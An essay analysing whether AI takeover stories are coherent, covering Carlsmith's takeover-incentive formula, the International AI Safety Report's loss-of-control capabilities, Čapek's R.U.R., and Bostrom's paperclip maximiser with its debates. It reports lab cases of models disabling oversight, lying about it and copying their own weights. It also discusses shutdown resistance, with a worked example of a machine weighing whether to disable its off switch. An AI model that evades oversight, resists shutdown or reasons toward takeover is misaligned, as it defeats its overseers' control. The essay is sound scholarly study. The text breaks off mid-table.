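# AI takeover stories: whether they are coherent and what social purposes they serve

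## What an AI takeover story claims and what would make it coherent

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power and leave humanity unable to decide its own future. Karel Čapek put a revolt of artificial workers on stage in 1921, before the technology existed, and the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener later worried about machines that people could not control. Philosophers, forecasters, company executives and government advisers now tell versions of the same story.

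Some of these versions are takeover scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a takeover could happen that their authors present as possible or likely. Any version, whether a film or a forecast, is a takeover narrative when we consider its effect on an audience. We can ask of each version whether one system, or one set of systems, could have all the capacities the plot gives it, and what telling the story does and for whom.

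### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to shape what happens to it, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction is the death of every human being. Writers on AI risk often use these words and "takeover" interchangeably, though the three concepts are almost entirely distinct.

AI takeover, human disempowerment and human extinction are different outcomes. If AI systems came to run the armies, the banks and the power grid and ignored every human instruction, but left eight billion people alive and fed, that would be takeover without extinction. Humans could also be disempowered without a machine seizing anything. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, first circulated as a working paper in April 2024, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales mentions the case in which AI makes the world so complex that people struggle to understand or steer it. Extinction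 doesn't require takeover either, since an asteroid could kill everyone with no AI involved. Bales also describes a case in which humans die out but, in a sense, keep their say, because AI systems carry out a plan that humans drew up beforehand.

The definition rules out a takeover that leaves humanity's power intact. AI systems could grow very powerful while people went on deciding their own future, but that would not be a takeover. Bales asks whether growth in AI power would lead to humanity losing power, a question he thinks most of the literature has neglected.

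### Why AI could gain power without humans losing it

Bales borrows fellow philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of power as, roughly, whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Examples include money and control of computing hardware or energy. A simple argument is that if one party's gain in power is always another's loss, machines that gain power must take it from somebody, most obviously people.

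Bales thinks this argument relies on using "power" in two senses. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, while power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A basketball coach has power over her team when she sets the training and the positions, but if the players consent and benefit, nobody is worse off. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, which always has a loser because someone must be dominated. Gaining power-to doesn't require a loser. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can her patients.

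With the two meanings apart, the argument reads:

1. Whenever one party gains illegitimate power-over, another party loses power.
2. AI systems will gain power-to.
3. Therefore humans will lose power.

The conclusion does not follow. We can't just put power-over in the second premise instead, because the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is a reason for expecting them to seek power-to. That reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources.

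The argument needs a further step to reach disempowerment, and Bales offers two possibilities. An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off and building a rival. Or it might gain power-to in a way that deprives people of theirs, by taking the land, energy and materials they live on.

An AI system would benefit from controlling people only if its abilities fell within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A less capable system could not subdue anyone, and a more capable one would have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human anger. Even inside the zone, the system would benefit only if force worked better than trade. Between nations it often does not, because war harms the winner too. People attacked by one AI system would also fight back with whatever other systems they still controlled. The motive to take resources is not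 confined to this zone, since a system can use up what people need without caring what they do. Whether a system has that motive depends on how far its goals reach. One that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more resources, while one that must advise on a single stock trade within the next minute needs very little.

The losses also vary. Besides domination, Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people can no longer secure food, shelter and a decent daily life, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. In one of his cases, humans keep Earth, with weapons powerful enough to deter attack, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. The humans live well and govern themselves, but they have no say in nearly everything civilisation does. Bales leaves open whether this borderline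 case counts as disempowerment.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known theorists of takeover, imagine systems that are radically more capable than people and pursue power without limit. Bales thinks that if they are right about this, the case that AI will disempower humans is relatively strong. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

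### When trying to take over would be rational

Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) asks what would have to be true for an AI system to rationally try to take over the world. He sorts the prerequisites into agency, the content of the system's goals, and incentives.

In terms of agency, the system must be able to search over plans, choose among them by some criterion and carry them out. Its behaviour in the case at hand must also result from such planning. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, may be able to write a good plan even if its own output does not result from one. The system must also stick to the plan it chose, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day. Finally, it must consider takeover as an option, which people do not normally do when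 pursuing everyday goals such as buying coffee.

At least some of the system's goals must concern outcomes in the world over a period long enough for it to seize power and then use it. A system whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from seizing power if that takes longer. Carlsmith considers this condition a weak point in the classic arguments. Companies have reasons to build systems that pursue goals over months or years, but it is much less clear that anyone needs a system with goals for the whole future of the universe.

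Incentives take the most work. Carlsmith sets them out in words and a diagram, but because he assumes that the system weighs its options roughly by expected value, they fit on one line. Let *p* be the system's estimate of its chance of success. Let *A* be the value it places on the world it would rule (its ambition), *I* its aversion to what it would have to do on the way (its inhibition), *F* its aversion to trying and failing, and *S* the value of its best option that involves no takeover. Then an attempt is rational when

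*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

In a 2025 restatement, Carlsmith illustrates the trade-off with an employee who wonders whether to hack her company's payment system for about $10 million. She gives herself even odds of success. If she succeeds, she will have to go on the run under another identity, so *A* is what $10 million is worth to a fugitive. At even odds the condition becomes *A* > *I* + *F* + 2*S*, so the money has to outweigh the sum of her scruples, her fear of getting caught and twice the value of her present life.

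If *p* is nearly 1 and the system has so many routes to power that it can always find one it doesn't object to, neither fear of failure nor inhibition holds it back. The condition then reduces to *A* > *S*, meaning only that the system sees some advantage in having taken over. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk draws much of its force from this extreme. If takeover is hard, or possible only by a few routes, whether the system would attempt it depends on details of its motives that the classic arguments seldom examine. He still finds it "worryingly plausible" that a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, could end up in a position where takeover is this easy, though he thinks people may well be able to prevent it.

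### Four requirements

Between them, Bales's conditions and Carlsmith's come down to four things that the author of a takeover story has to supply.

1. An aim that power would serve. The system must select its actions because they promote some outcome, and must do better by that outcome with power than without. It need not hate anyone, or feel anything. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that the argument assumes neither consciousness nor humanlike desires.
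2. The planning to pursue that aim, which covers Carlsmith's conditions on agency.
3. The means to overcome resistance. These determine *p*. They might be weapons, money, persuasion or sheer numbers of copies, and they might include authority that people handed over willingly, as when an army lets software control its drones.
4. Upkeep, meaning that the system can keep itself running afterwards. Carlsmith writes of gaining and maintaining power, and maintenance is the half that storytellers tend to skip. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Bales observes in a footnote that a system might be strong in the respects that let it seize power and weak in others, so that it still benefited from human labour.

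A story is coherent if it contains no contradiction and the same system or systems can have each of these when the plot requires it. All four can be plausible separately but incompatible together. Upkeep, for instance, can conflict with means. If a system relies on people to run its power stations, it can't use a weapon that kills them all without losing its power supply. If it doesn't rely on people, it must already have its own robots and factories, and the author has to explain how it got them before anyone objected. People have also long disputed whether a brilliant planner could keep a foolish aim. One answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

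Spreading the capacities over several AI systems eases some of these problems but creates others. The systems have to cooperate, and if their aims differ, each can expect a smaller share of the power afterwards, which reduces *A* in Carlsmith's terms. He notes that the classic arguments have paid much less attention to this case than to takeover by a single system.

### Contradictory, possible, likely

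A film's plot is contradictory if the machines depend on human technicians for their electricity, kill every human and then rule for a thousand years. It would be consistent if the machines stopped working within days of the killing. A story is also consistent if a system copies itself to data centres in several countries, earns money online and pays people to keep the power on while it works against their governments. That makes the story possible in principle, but doesn't show how probable it is.

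Calling a takeover likely requires evidence about the systems people are building and how they use them. Yudkowsky makes a claim this strong when he takes human extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI. Carlsmith has put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 percent, which is alarming even if a catastrophe remains unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the risk is even that high. Bales and colleagues, who report all three positions, advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to establish plausibility rather than proof.

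Part of the spread comes from the number of steps in the argument. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists three: systems with many different goals will have a motive to seek power, they will thereby disempower humanity, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. A critic can accept one step and reject the next. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole sequence about 51 percent.

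In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". In their scheme, the phrase describes the direction and quality of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. They found signs of most of the properties, largely in artificial test settings, but could not confidently apply any study's results to real use. They looked only at models available up to mid-2025.

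### What a story does, and whether it is true

An AI takeover story can sell tickets, raise money for research, win support for a law, or make a company's product look powerful. It may also help an audience picture a dry argument, or frighten them briefly. Studying audiences, budgets and legislation can show which of these effects a story had, but not whether the machine's plan would work.

People's reasons for telling a takeover story don't settle whether it is true, though it is tempting to judge it that way. A smoke-alarm salesman has an obvious reason to call your wiring dangerous, but it may be dangerous anyway, and an electrician can check. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Sincerity isn't a reliable test either, since preachers have sincerely predicted that the world would end on dates that have now passed.

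People on both sides of the AI debate also have possible motives for their views, but identifying those motives doesn't help us judge the threat. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. As Bales notes, LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Bengio and Hinton take it seriously. LeCun was then at Meta, which has a commercial interest in the public not worrying about AI. Bengio now leads LawZero, a nonprofit founded because of worries about AI safety.

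Motive does matter when a claim rests on somebody's word. If a company reports that its unreleased model tried to escape, and nobody outside can repeat the test, the company's interests are a fair reason to withhold belief. Those interests matter much less once outsiders can rerun the experiment. Attention can also distort which results people hear about. Uuk and colleagues chose their studies partly for their influence, and warn that this probably favours striking findings because null results attract less notice. Three of the six authors list the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, among their affiliations. The team's verdict, "weakly plausible", is less alarming than a suspicious reader might have expected, but the way to test it is to check how they graded the 19 studies.

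### The capabilities on the experts' list

The second *International AI Safety Report* contains the nearest thing to an official list of what a takeover would require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published it in February 2026 with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report uses the term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This is broader than takeover, since a system could be outside anyone's control without ruling anything. The report concentrates on cases in which systems actively undermine control, and it lists seven relevant capabilities without claiming that the list is complete. The seven capabilities compare with the four requirements as follows.

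| Capability | What it means | Requirement it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using tools | Planning |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its setting, such as whether it is in a test | Planning |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Planning and means |
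| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Means |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round or disabling monitoring | Means |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to act or believe | Means |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Upkeep, in part |

The list of capabilities leaves out aim because Bengio and colleagues treat it separately, as a "propensity" to use the capabilities harmfully. They add another factor, a deployment setting that gives the system access and opportunity. The list barely covers upkeep. A system that copies itself to a new computer lasts only as long as somebody keeps that computer running, and the list doesn't include power stations or factories.

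In February 2026 they saw early signs of these capabilities, though none at the level that loss of control would require. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One had copied what researchers presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools, still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. A real loss of control would also require several capabilities in combination, over long periods and outside the laboratory.

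That assessment was likely to become outdated quickly, since the same authors estimated that the length of task agents can handle doubles about every seven months. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed seizing money and computing resources, cyberattacks and AI research among the capabilities that undermine control. It also gave Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as an example of a system whose skill at cyber offence calls for continuous monitoring.

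Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others find them implausible because they expect either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two groups disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Experts also disagree about which combination of capabilities, at what level, would be enough.

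## Čapek's R.U.R.: a robot revolt about labour

In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, artificial workers kill every human being but one, then find that they can't replace themselves as they wear out. The play introduced the word "robot". English-speaking audiences first knew the play through the 1923 version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, who left out a robot called Damon.

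### Workers who want nothing

The robots are made of flesh, not metal. A company on a remote island makes them from an artificial living substance, using a design by the engineer young Rossum, who left out whatever doesn't help with work. On this view, the best worker is the cheapest, meaning the one with the fewest needs. A robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and the best ones last about twenty years. They are intelligent and remember everything, but they enjoy nothing and fear nothing. When the general manager, Harry Domin, offers to have his robot typist cut open to prove to a visitor that she isn't human, the typist, who knows only that she would "cease to move", doesn't object.

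The visitor, Helena Glory, has come to liberate the robots on behalf of a Humanity League, but she marries Domin. By the second act, ten years later, she has persuaded Dr Gall, the company's chief physiologist, to make some robots more like people, hoping they would understand humans better and be unable to hate them. Gall can't supply a soul, but he has secretly altered the bodies of a few hundred robots, chiefly their "irritability". One of them, Radius, smashes statues and tells Helena that he wants to be "master over people". Radius sweats with fear when Gall threatens him with the stamping mill, where faulty robots go.

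The ordinary robots have meanwhile changed the world without wanting to. When workers in America rose up and smashed robots, people armed the robots against the workers, and governments then turned robots into soldiers. Women have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers keep ordering. Helena decides to end production herself and burns both copies of old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make a robot. She doesn't know that Domin and his colleagues are counting on it to make rebel robots accept terms.

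The attack comes the same day. The robots spare only Alquist, the company's builder, because he works with his hands. A year later they have dug a billion tons of coal and keep nine million spindles running day and night, and they have no room left for what they make. Eight million of them have died within the year, and in twenty years none will remain. They beg Alquist for the formula, which he never knew. In the last scene two robots fall in love, each offers to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

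### How well the revolt holds together

The robots of the first act have no aim that power would serve, so Čapek gives them one by having Gall add feeling to a few of them. (Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser later raised the question of whether an aim requires feeling at all.) Busman, the company's business manager, doubts that Gall's alteration explains anything. He calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and calls the change "of no consequence whatsoever". He thinks the sheer number of robots ruined them, and that customers' demand set that number. But the number explains only how the robots could win. Robots were already numerous before Gall altered a few of them, and they had shown no wish to rule anybody.

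Gall's explanation also has a gap, since it's unclear how a few hundred malcontents could move hundreds of millions of workers who want nothing. The workers may simply have obeyed, which would require no aim of their own. Robot soldiers had already killed 700,000 civilians, apparently because their commander told them to, and the rebels' manifesto is also an order: "we command you to kill all mankind". It's still unclear why the workers would start taking orders from robots instead of their owners. David Wyllie's fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.* contains a clue. In it, Gall says he sold Damon, the best of his altered robots, to a firm in Le Havre, the city where the robots form their first union. Selver and Playfair kept the city but cut Damon, so their audiences couldn't connect him to the union.

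The rebels plan competently, seizing firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. The managers on the island have been cut off for a week. When the mail boat arrives exactly on time, they take this as proof that humans are still in charge and drink to the defeat of the revolt, but the boat carries only copies of the rebels' manifesto.

People gave the robots the means to revolt. One manager estimates that robots outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one, and European governments have trained them to shoot. The robots already do the world's work and fight its wars, so they can take over without being superintelligent.

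The robots had thought about upkeep after victory, since their manifesto contains instructions to save factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials. But they overlooked the making of new robots, the one process they couldn't carry out themselves. This was less foolish than it looks, because the manuscript with the formula existed until that morning and Busman assumed the robots would find it. Killing Gall was a worse mistake, because he might have recreated the formula in time. He says this could take years of experiments, and the robots had about twenty years left. In terms of Carlsmith's condition for a rational takeover attempt, the robots overvalued the world they would rule.

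Čapek's robots win the war and then start dying out, and this part of the plot is consistent. The final scene is harder to defend, since the robots have just told Alquist that their makers left them sterile, and love would not obviously make them fertile. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, notes that Čapek expressed uncertainty about the ending in diaries and interviews.

### What Čapek was writing about

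The word "robot", which Čapek credited to his brother Josef, comes from *robota*, the Czech for forced labour. Feudal servitude was not a distant memory for Czechs, as Engelsberg Ideas points out in *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*. The Austrian Empire did not abolish the *robota* that peasants owed their lords until 1848, within the lifetime of the oldest people in the play's first audiences.

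The characters argue about work throughout. Domin wants to abolish poverty and drudgery so that people can live "only to perfect" themselves. Alquist, who would rather lay bricks than draw up plans, thinks there was some virtue in toil. He tells Domin that the shareholders dream of dividends, and that those dividends have ruined mankind. Even when the robots have surrounded the house, Domin defends the dream of an aristocracy served by "millions of mechanical slaves". Čapek gives him a reasonable case, since his disgust at poverty is sincere and cheap robots have cut the price of bread.

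Čapek was also thinking about war. Jordan writes in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* that the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War had appalled Čapek, and that he distrusted utopian hopes for technology. After the premiere he told a London magazine, the *Saturday Review*, that people had lost control of what their own brains had produced, and he called this "the comedy of science". In the play, Gall says it was criminal of old Europe to teach the robots to fight.

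The Russian Revolution was three years old when Čapek wrote the play, and the rebels' appeal to "Robots throughout the world" sounds much like the *Communist Manifesto*. In a 1924 essay on why he was not a communist, which Kinyon quotes, Čapek said that both the bourgeoisie and communism were foreign to him, the first because it could not or would not help, and the second because it offered power where people needed help. In Czech this is a pun on *moc* (power) and *pomoc* (help).

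The robots drew most of the attention in London, where George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play. Čapek thought this was a mistake. "I was much more interested in men than in Robots," he replied, as quoted in Seton Hill University's guide *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The English text supports his account. When Alquist asks why the robots destroyed humanity, Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary if you want to be human, and advises him to read history.

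Some early critics saw little of this. *Russians at Large* (1922), in the Nevada State Journal, mentioned the play alongside a New York fashion for all things Russian and summed up the plot as "the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923), a review in London's *Spectator*, called it a melodrama that one might mistake for a play of ideas. The New York producers reported an "immediate and enthusiastic welcome" in their own publicity, which Blackbird reprinted as *Producer's Note* (2022). These notices show that people could enjoy *R.U.R.* as a monster story from the start, but not how many in the audience also thought about labour.

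### Masters and slaves, owners and workers

Kinyon reads the revolt through the German philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which one person becomes master by risking death to make another acknowledge him. The master comes to depend on the slave's work, while the slave gains independence by doing it. A master who kills his opponent defeats his own purpose, because a dead man can't acknowledge him.

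Kinyon's evidence comes from the Czech text. Radius first says he wants no *pán* (lord or master) over him, then that he wants to be *pán lidí* (lord of humans). Czech speakers can omit the pronoun *já* ("I"), and Radius does so in this exchange until he announces that he wants to rule people. He also tells Helena that robots do everything while humans only give orders, which is close to Hegel's point about work. After the massacre, no one is left for him to rule. Kinyon adds that Čapek knew this philosophy well and often criticised it in his doctoral dissertation.

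This is strong evidence that the play is about mastery, but the link to Hegel is weaker. *Pán* is also the everyday Czech word for "sir", so it would appear often in any play about managers and servants, and Čapek could easily have thought of a worker telling his employer who does the work without Hegel's influence.

In their 2019 article "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality", Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. The hope of a life without work comes with the fear of becoming obsolete, and the hope of power over others comes with the fear that the machines will rise up. *R.U.R.* fits both pairs, since Domin promises ease and people become superfluous, and governments buy robots to dominate their neighbours and then face an uprising. A survey like this can show that the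 pattern recurs across many plots, but not what any one author meant.

Dihal has also written about machine uprisings as slave revolts, and much in *R.U.R.* supports that reading. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her, because the council bought them. The company ships them as freight. Helena arrives as a kind of abolitionist, and the managers find the idea of paying robots wages hilarious. The crucial difference is that Čapek's robots, unlike human slaves, needed a physiologist to give them a reason to revolt.

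A class reading relies on different details, such as the placards advertising cheap labour, the American workers who smash the robots, and the shareholders who refuse to slow production. In The Wire, an Indian news site, the novelist Omair Ahmad reads current fears about AI in this way. He recalls the Luddites, English artisans of the early nineteenth century who broke machines to bargain over pay. Factory owners were using the machines to replace skilled workers with cheaper ones. Ahmad thinks that technology magnates want to do the same today, and that talk of hyper-intelligent robots distracts people from this. He concludes that a robot future seems inevitable, but that the machines are unlikely to complain.

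### Butler's takeover without a revolt

People had imagined machines coming to dominate humans without a fight long before Čapek. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler was an Englishman who had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand, according to the historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*. His letter treated machines as a new branch of life that had started with the lever, the wedge and the pulley and was evolving much faster than animals had.

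In Butler's version, humans cause the takeover themselves. They keep improving machines because better machines are useful, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Eventually "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". Butler describes the machines as perfectly calm and free of greed and jealousy, and adds that "Ambition will never torture them." He expects them to treat people kindly, much as people treat useful animals, because they will still need humans to build, feed and repair them. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and argues that if readers think this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

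Butler's tone is playful, and the "evolution" he describes is a history of human engineering. Still, his story avoids the problems Čapek had to solve, because the machines need no aims, plans or weapons, and people maintain them willingly. It's debatable whether this is a takeover, since something without aims may not be able to hold power. But a society that can't give up its machines even when it wants to has lost much of its control over its future.

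*R.U.R.* contains a version of Butler's plot even before the robots attack the managers. Humanity is already dying out through dependence on its robots, and the revolt only speeds up the process. Births have stopped, and Gall tells Helena that nobody has the courage to demand an end to robot manufacture, because people would stone to death anyone who did.

### If the story is about workers, could machines still revolt?

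Reading *R.U.R.* as a play about labour doesn't show that there is nothing to fear from machines. The view that its robots stand for workers or slaves is well supported, and many of the play's admirers who fear the robots may really fear the people they stand for. Similarly, many readers take Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* to be about the Nazi occupation of France without concluding that plague is harmless.

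The labour reading weakens the argument that intelligent machines would revolt because they resented their servitude, if that idea comes mainly from stories like Čapek's. Čapek took the motive from human history and needed Gall to build it into the robots before the plot could start, so the story is no evidence that real machines would have it. But resentment is not among Carlsmith's conditions for rational power-seeking, and one has to study a system to find out whether it meets them.

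Ahmad holds that feelings depend on the kind of body a creature has, so slavery, autonomy and justice would be alien concepts to a computer. If he's right, a machine wouldn't rebel for Radius's reasons. It might still have some other reason to seek power, and on Butler's account it could become dominant without any motive.

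## Bostrom's paperclip maximiser: can a machine without desires seek power?

Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment gives a machine a reason to seek power that doesn't depend on resentment or any other feeling. The machine is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contains an early published version, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the machine's goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Nobody programmed it to hurt people, but its factories leave no room for them on Earth.

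Paperclips were Bostrom's example of a completely arbitrary goal. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that had serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to free itself, since artificial minds need not share human motives. He thought the danger lay in the choice of goal, but still concluded that people should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help them survive other threats, such as advanced nanotechnology used in war or terrorism.

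Whether such a capable system could keep such a foolish goal is a separate dispute. Even if it could, the story still needs a reason why a system that makes paperclips would seek power.

### What almost any goal would call for

Instrumental convergence supplies that step. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies it first to survival, which an agent may value merely as a means to its goal.

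One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the machine still exists next year, it can count more sand then, so it has a reason to keep existing even if its designers attached no value to its survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to calculate the digits of pi, because a pi-calculating machine would count no sand. Bostrom calls this second aim goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more basic than survival. People can copy software, so the machine loses little if one copy stops while another keeps counting.

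In some cases, though, an agent may have reason to change its final goals. If others can inspect its goals and won't trade with it because they expect it to break its promises, it might do better by giving itself a new final goal of keeping its word. Bostrom also mentions agents that have preferences about their own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that filing a tax return helps people with very different aims stay out of trouble, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

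### Searle and Boden: no motive, no takeover

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. Searle was known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. He took it to show that a computer can run a program without understanding anything. His argument against a machine uprising goes roughly like this:

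1. A computer that set out to destroy us would need a real motive for doing so.
2. Only a conscious being can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So computers can't set out to destroy us, and an uprising is not a real danger.

The third premise rests on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks and things that exist only relative to an observer. For Searle, consciousness is of the first kind and computation is of the second. In an example from COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, a computer that takes in 2 and 2 and puts out 4 has done addition only if a person reads the marks as numbers. Searle concludes that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

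Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, came to a similar conclusion by way of needs. Boden's *Robot says: Whatever* (2018), an essay for the magazine Aeon, opens with a Henry James character to whom no other person has ever really mattered. That sets him apart from other people, she writes, but not from AI systems, for which nothing matters. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her verdict on whether robots would take over: "they certainly won't want to", because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". In steps:

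1. To want power, a system must care about something.
2. Caring grows out of needs, and only living organisms have needs.
3. A computer is an artefact, and we can always explain its goals by the goals of some human being.
4. So a computer will not want power.

She writes that a man in a baker's queue may be hungry, or hoping to impress a guest with his sandwiches, or planning to test the rye for ergot poisoning. Each purpose connects to others and ultimately to his needs. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had nothing comparable behind its moves and took no satisfaction in winning. Garry Kasparov, by contrast, was devastated when a computer beat him at chess in 1997.

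Boden also accused Omohundro of begging the question by assuming that AI systems can care about their own preservation.

Others have since repeated the objection. Inman Harvey (2024) writes that AI developers have overwhelmingly made tools with no motivations of their own, so we may blame only the human users if anything goes wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, in which the language model GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA and went to a website for hiring people. According to the essay, tales of AI developing a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models".

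### Harm without malice

Bostrom's machine needs only behaviour organised towards an outcome, not the desires that Searle and Boden deny it. A chess program already behaves this way on a small scale. It protects its queen while she is useful and gives her up when that wins the game. Boden is surely right that the program feels nothing about the queen, but it can still beat a human player.

Before Searle's review appeared, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not anything inside them is conscious. For the purposes of the argument, he proposed measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. A commenter called rgb quotes him in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a forum discussion that Forumite (2022) started.

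Searle had considered this reply. He agreed that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane or win at chess. But he wrote that "if we are worried about a maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real, which requires consciousness.

That answer addresses only the fear of a malicious machine, and the paperclip maximiser has no malice. MIRI, a research institute that had long warned of AI takeover, complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Searle's review scarcely touched on Bostrom's actual ideas, and on this point the complaint is fair. Searle himself grants that an unconscious computer can fly a plane, which means it can keep a complicated process on course towards a result. He therefore needs a further argument to show that the result could never be harmful.

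His point about observers doesn't supply it. A computer that controls a dam may compute nothing unless somebody interprets its output, but it will still flood the valley if it opens the floodgates at the wrong time.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, disagrees with Searle because he thinks the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google went to great lengths to make its driverless cars safe, though nobody supposed they were malicious. Hibbard worries about computers that will run the world economy. He also describes machines that receive approval for good results and find a way to alter its source, for instance by changing the people who give it.

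Searle could still argue that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them. *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, a blogger's summary, compares computers in this respect to fire and nuclear reactions. The comparison doesn't support the claim well, because fires can spread from well-kept hearths and reactors can fail while their operators are trying to run them safely.

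Boden's position is less clear, because she conceded part of the reply herself. She told the British Academy Review in 2018 that robots don't want anything and "do what they are designed to do", but added that in solving the problems we set, they might come up with solutions "which don't suit us". The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case of such a solution. Her second reason for not worrying was that robots would not be intelligent enough, but that is a forecast about ability and doesn't depend on whether they have feelings. Her confidence in design is also weaker than it sounds. Bostrom agrees that we could predict a superintelligence's behaviour from its design, provided its designers succeed in giving it the goal they intended.

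Her premise about needs is also open to question. In *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), the blogger Rhys Taylor argues that anything that persists and spreads needs certain things, whether or not it wants them. He adds that her charge against Omohundro applies to her too, since she assumes that no artificial system could ever have desires and doesn't say what would prevent it. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Taylor's, because a machine may have a use for electricity, as a means to making paperclips, without needing it in Boden's sense.

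Searle and Boden's objection is still a good argument against stories in which the machines hate us or are sick of taking orders, as Radius is in *R.U.R.*, but it doesn't show that a machine without feelings is safe. Bostrom shows that a machine that cares about nothing could have an aim that power would serve. He doesn't show that any real machine has such an aim, or that seizing power would be the best way for such a machine to achieve it.

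### When resisting shutdown pays

The last of these gaps is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a machine chooses whichever action has the highest expected output of paperclips. If it runs to the end, it will make 100,000, but there is a 10 percent risk that its owners switch it off after 50,000. The machine could prevent this, for example by disabling the switch, but doing so would reduce its output by 2,000. There might also be a 20 percent chance that the owners catch it doing this and scrap it before it has made any paperclips.

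| Action | Calculation | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
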